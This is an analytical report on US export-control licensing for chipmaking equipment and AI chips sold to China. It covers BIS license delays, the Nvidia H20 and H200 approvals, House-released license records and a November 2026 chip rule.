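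Applied Materials' share price doesn't isolate the cost of the license delays either. The shares fell nearly 13% in extended trading (South China Morning Post, *Applied Materials shares fall 13% after forecast hit by China pause*), but investors were also reacting to weaker orders, unrelated to licenses, from makers of the most advanced chips. Hill estimated that weakness at about $500 million.

### Whether the delays bought security

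A slow review can be justified if it keeps dangerous technology from the wrong buyer. This argument predates the current administration. Kendler, who served under Biden, told senators in 2024 that BIS and its partner agencies put thorough checks of intelligence and public information ahead of speed for China applications. The agencies denied or returned about 30% of the China applications they reviewed in 2023, twice the rate for all applications, though some of the returns were presumably for paperwork problems.

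The stakes of a licensing decision are higher when the application involves a company on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports BIS data on 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2023. BIS approved 2,641, worth $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. These are license values, and actual shipments are far smaller. The average unsuccessful application was worth more than three times as much as the average approved one, so a hasty approval could have let through a very large sale.

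More time improves a review only if somebody uses it to check the buyer or the product, which does not happen while an application is on hold or needs only a signature. GAO also found problems in the reviews that waiting does not fix. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said that those conditions were redundant or did not apply. Officials at the reviewing agencies said that removing conditions without consulting them increases national security risks.

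A delay keeps the goods from the buyer while it lasts, but the value of that depends on whether the buyer can get something similar elsewhere. In the council's survey, 82% of companies said their pending licenses covered items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. Companies that want a license have an incentive to say so, and a comparable machine may still be worse. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also says that allied countries' controls do not fully match those of the United States, and that this is a particular concern for chipmaking equipment. When a Japanese or Dutch company can sell the machine, delaying the American one for a year may do little more than shift the sale to that company.

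If there is no good substitute, the delay protects security about as well as a denial would, but the applicant doesn't get the reasons or the right to appeal that come with a denial. BIS has good reason to be strict about chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting such equipment to a company on the Entity List. That case supports close checks on buyers and tough enforcement, but it doesn't justify making companies that do apply for a license wait a year for an answer, especially for routine sales to allies.

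## What became of the chip licenses and the backlog

Nvidia got licenses for the H20 in August 2025 and for the H200 by May 2026, but few sales followed at first. For both chips, months passed between the announcement that sales could go ahead and the first real revenue. After such an announcement, a company still needs a license and a buyer whose own government will let the goods in.

| Stage | H20 | H200 |
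|---|---|---|
| Permission announced | July 14, 2025 | December 8, 2025 |
| Licenses issued | From early August 2025 | By May 2026 |
| First shipments | Between late August and late October 2025 | Between May and mid-July 2026 |
| Revenue from licensed sales | About $50 million in the quarter to October 26, 2025 | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026 |

### The H20

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing on April 15 and warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips it had built and materials it had committed to buy. The final charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

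Those losses came from the new license requirement rather than the backlog. In mid-July Nvidia said it was filing applications to resume sales, and BIS issued the first licenses less than four weeks later, a short wait for a China case.

A US official told Reuters that, in return for the licenses, Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution bars taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. Nvidia wrote in its next quarterly report that officials expected 15% or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

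Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 27. In late August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the government had approved licenses for some customers but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She thought H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if the political obstacles eased. Actual H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, and a 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million.

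Kress said large orders never came, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. By the time BIS began to issue the licenses, Chinese government opposition was a bigger obstacle to sales than US licensing.

### The H200

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip. Nvidia still needed licenses, and BIS reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial until it changed that policy five weeks later.

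The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out the conditions for case-by-case review of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. An applicant must show that the exports won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have adopted export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must have tested the product's performance and security.

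The testing condition also helps the government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, and eligible chips incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The government also collects the tariff before anyone knows whether China will admit the chips.

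Deliveries lagged months behind approvals. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any.

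On July 14, Kessler told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (The Standard, 2026). According to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026), this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. BIS was still approving new buyers, and Reuters reported the same day that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips.

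### The House records

The best evidence on the licenses comes from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committees on request. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and Senator Warren asked for the H200 files two weeks after Trump's announcement and set a deadline of January 12, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). Kessler said in July that Commerce had sent Congress a confidential list of applications and their status.

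On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his statutory authority to publish AI chip license records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026.

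EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that BIS's tables are dated May 11 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". The tables are therefore consistent with the Reuters report from May that no chips had arrived, but they don't show how many arrived later.

The sizes of the approvals give some idea of how BIS made its decisions:

| Buyer | Supplier | Chips approved |
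|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Tencent subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |

The repeated 75,000 looks like a cap on what one supplier could sell to one buyer. If so, ByteDance and Tencent each got twice that amount by using two suppliers. Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated local news report on the documents. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies sought overall, but it didn't necessarily deny the rest, because it can approve a smaller quantity than requested and some applications may still have been pending in May.

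The choice of buyers drew the most criticism. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 272,000 of the approved chips, are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", although the tables cover approvals rather than deliveries. Inquisitr notes that the Defense Department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. That weakens the charge that BIS ignored the list, but not the concern about who would get the chips.

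Commerce responded that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said its licenses had "strict conditions and limited volumes".

It is less clear how well those conditions work after a sale. The committee interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, from December 1 to 3, 2026. Meeks said afterward that Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they had shipped to China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). This is one lawmaker's account of closed testimony, and Meeks has opposed the sales from the start. But if Teter did say this, Nvidia may be relying largely on its Chinese buyers to enforce the rules on themselves. Meeks expects to question both men again in 2027.

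### Why approved chips did not arrive

China has also restricted H200 imports to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology, even though those companies need more computing power. The restrictions eased somewhat in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

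In early November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). By then, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. At least 225,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves no more than about 655,000 for Nvidia. The stockpile would therefore be nearly everything Nvidia had permission to ship by then, although BIS approved more buyers later. Nearly all of it would also have reached Hong Kong after Kessler's testimony in mid-July.

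Nvidia's revenue also seems too low for a stockpile that large. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each. At a more realistic price of, say, $25,000, Nvidia would have sold 96,000 chips, which is much closer to the reported deliveries of 10,000 per company. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or Reuters's sources may have overstated how many there were.

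Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. With so many chips reportedly stuck in Hong Kong, there would have been little point in sending more. Political pressure was also growing in Washington, so Beijing's restrictions may not fully explain the halt.

The $2.4 billion was still far more than the H20 licenses had brought in, but it was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia has thrived without a large licensed business in China, but a smaller exporter waiting on one or two licenses may not be able to do the same.

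### Whether BIS cleared the wider backlog

High-level attention also got some chip licenses for other countries approved. In November 2025 BIS approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But approvals like these involve few applications, so settling every prominent chip case would barely change the wait for other exporters. By J News Network's count, 21 applications covered all the chips in the House records, while BIS decided about 30,500 applications in 2025.

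There is no good evidence that BIS has cleared the wider backlog. The latest annual figures, for 2025, leave out pending applications, and the 2026 surveys found companies still waiting many months.

BIS's budget rose 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase is for hundreds of new enforcement jobs rather than for Export Administration, according to Transport Topics. Enforcement staff can help licensing a little, for instance by checking a foreign buyer before BIS decides, but they can't replace the engineers and licensing officers who left.

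In the spring of 2026, a person familiar with BIS's operations said the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July. BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, so reaching that goal would have restored its size, but not its experience or its balance between licensing and enforcement. It is unclear whether BIS reached the goal, though Kessler was still asking Congress for hiring money in July.

In a July 29 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Warren asked how many people had left BIS since Trump returned to office, how many it had replaced and how many of the jobs it was eliminating permanently. She also asked whether BIS was refusing to process certain applications and whether Kessler was reviewing them himself. She requested answers by August 12.

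Warren also complained that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, after adding more than 460 entries in each of 2022 and 2023. Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. When Meeks made a similar criticism, Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. The pause may have kept down new license applications, since each listing creates new license requirements. It also suggests that trade diplomacy was still shaping export controls a year after the H20 licenses.

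In July 2026 the administration loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates. Warren said the change gave the Emirati AI company G42 access to advanced chips without a license. Changes like this can shrink the backlog even if BIS processes applications no faster. The bureau's priorities seem to have stayed the same. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department in November as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

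### The November 2026 chip rule

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, will probably add to the workload. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, but this removes hardly any applications from the queue because BIS never enforced that rule.

The new requirements add work because exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted to other buyers. The exemption for companies with American parents should spare many large cloud providers, but local companies and other foreign buyers will need licenses. The Commerce Secretary can also add more countries.

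Under a separate requirement, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or in certain other countries under US arms embargoes. This closes a gap in the earlier controls, which required a license to sell the chips to a Chinese company abroad but did not stop that company from using them remotely. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products, are exempt.

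BIS will review the data center applications case by case, so officers will have to look into each operator's customers and owners. Operators that were already supplying such companies must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS's rules also give it 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that filed on the first day could miss the deadline if BIS took even one day longer.
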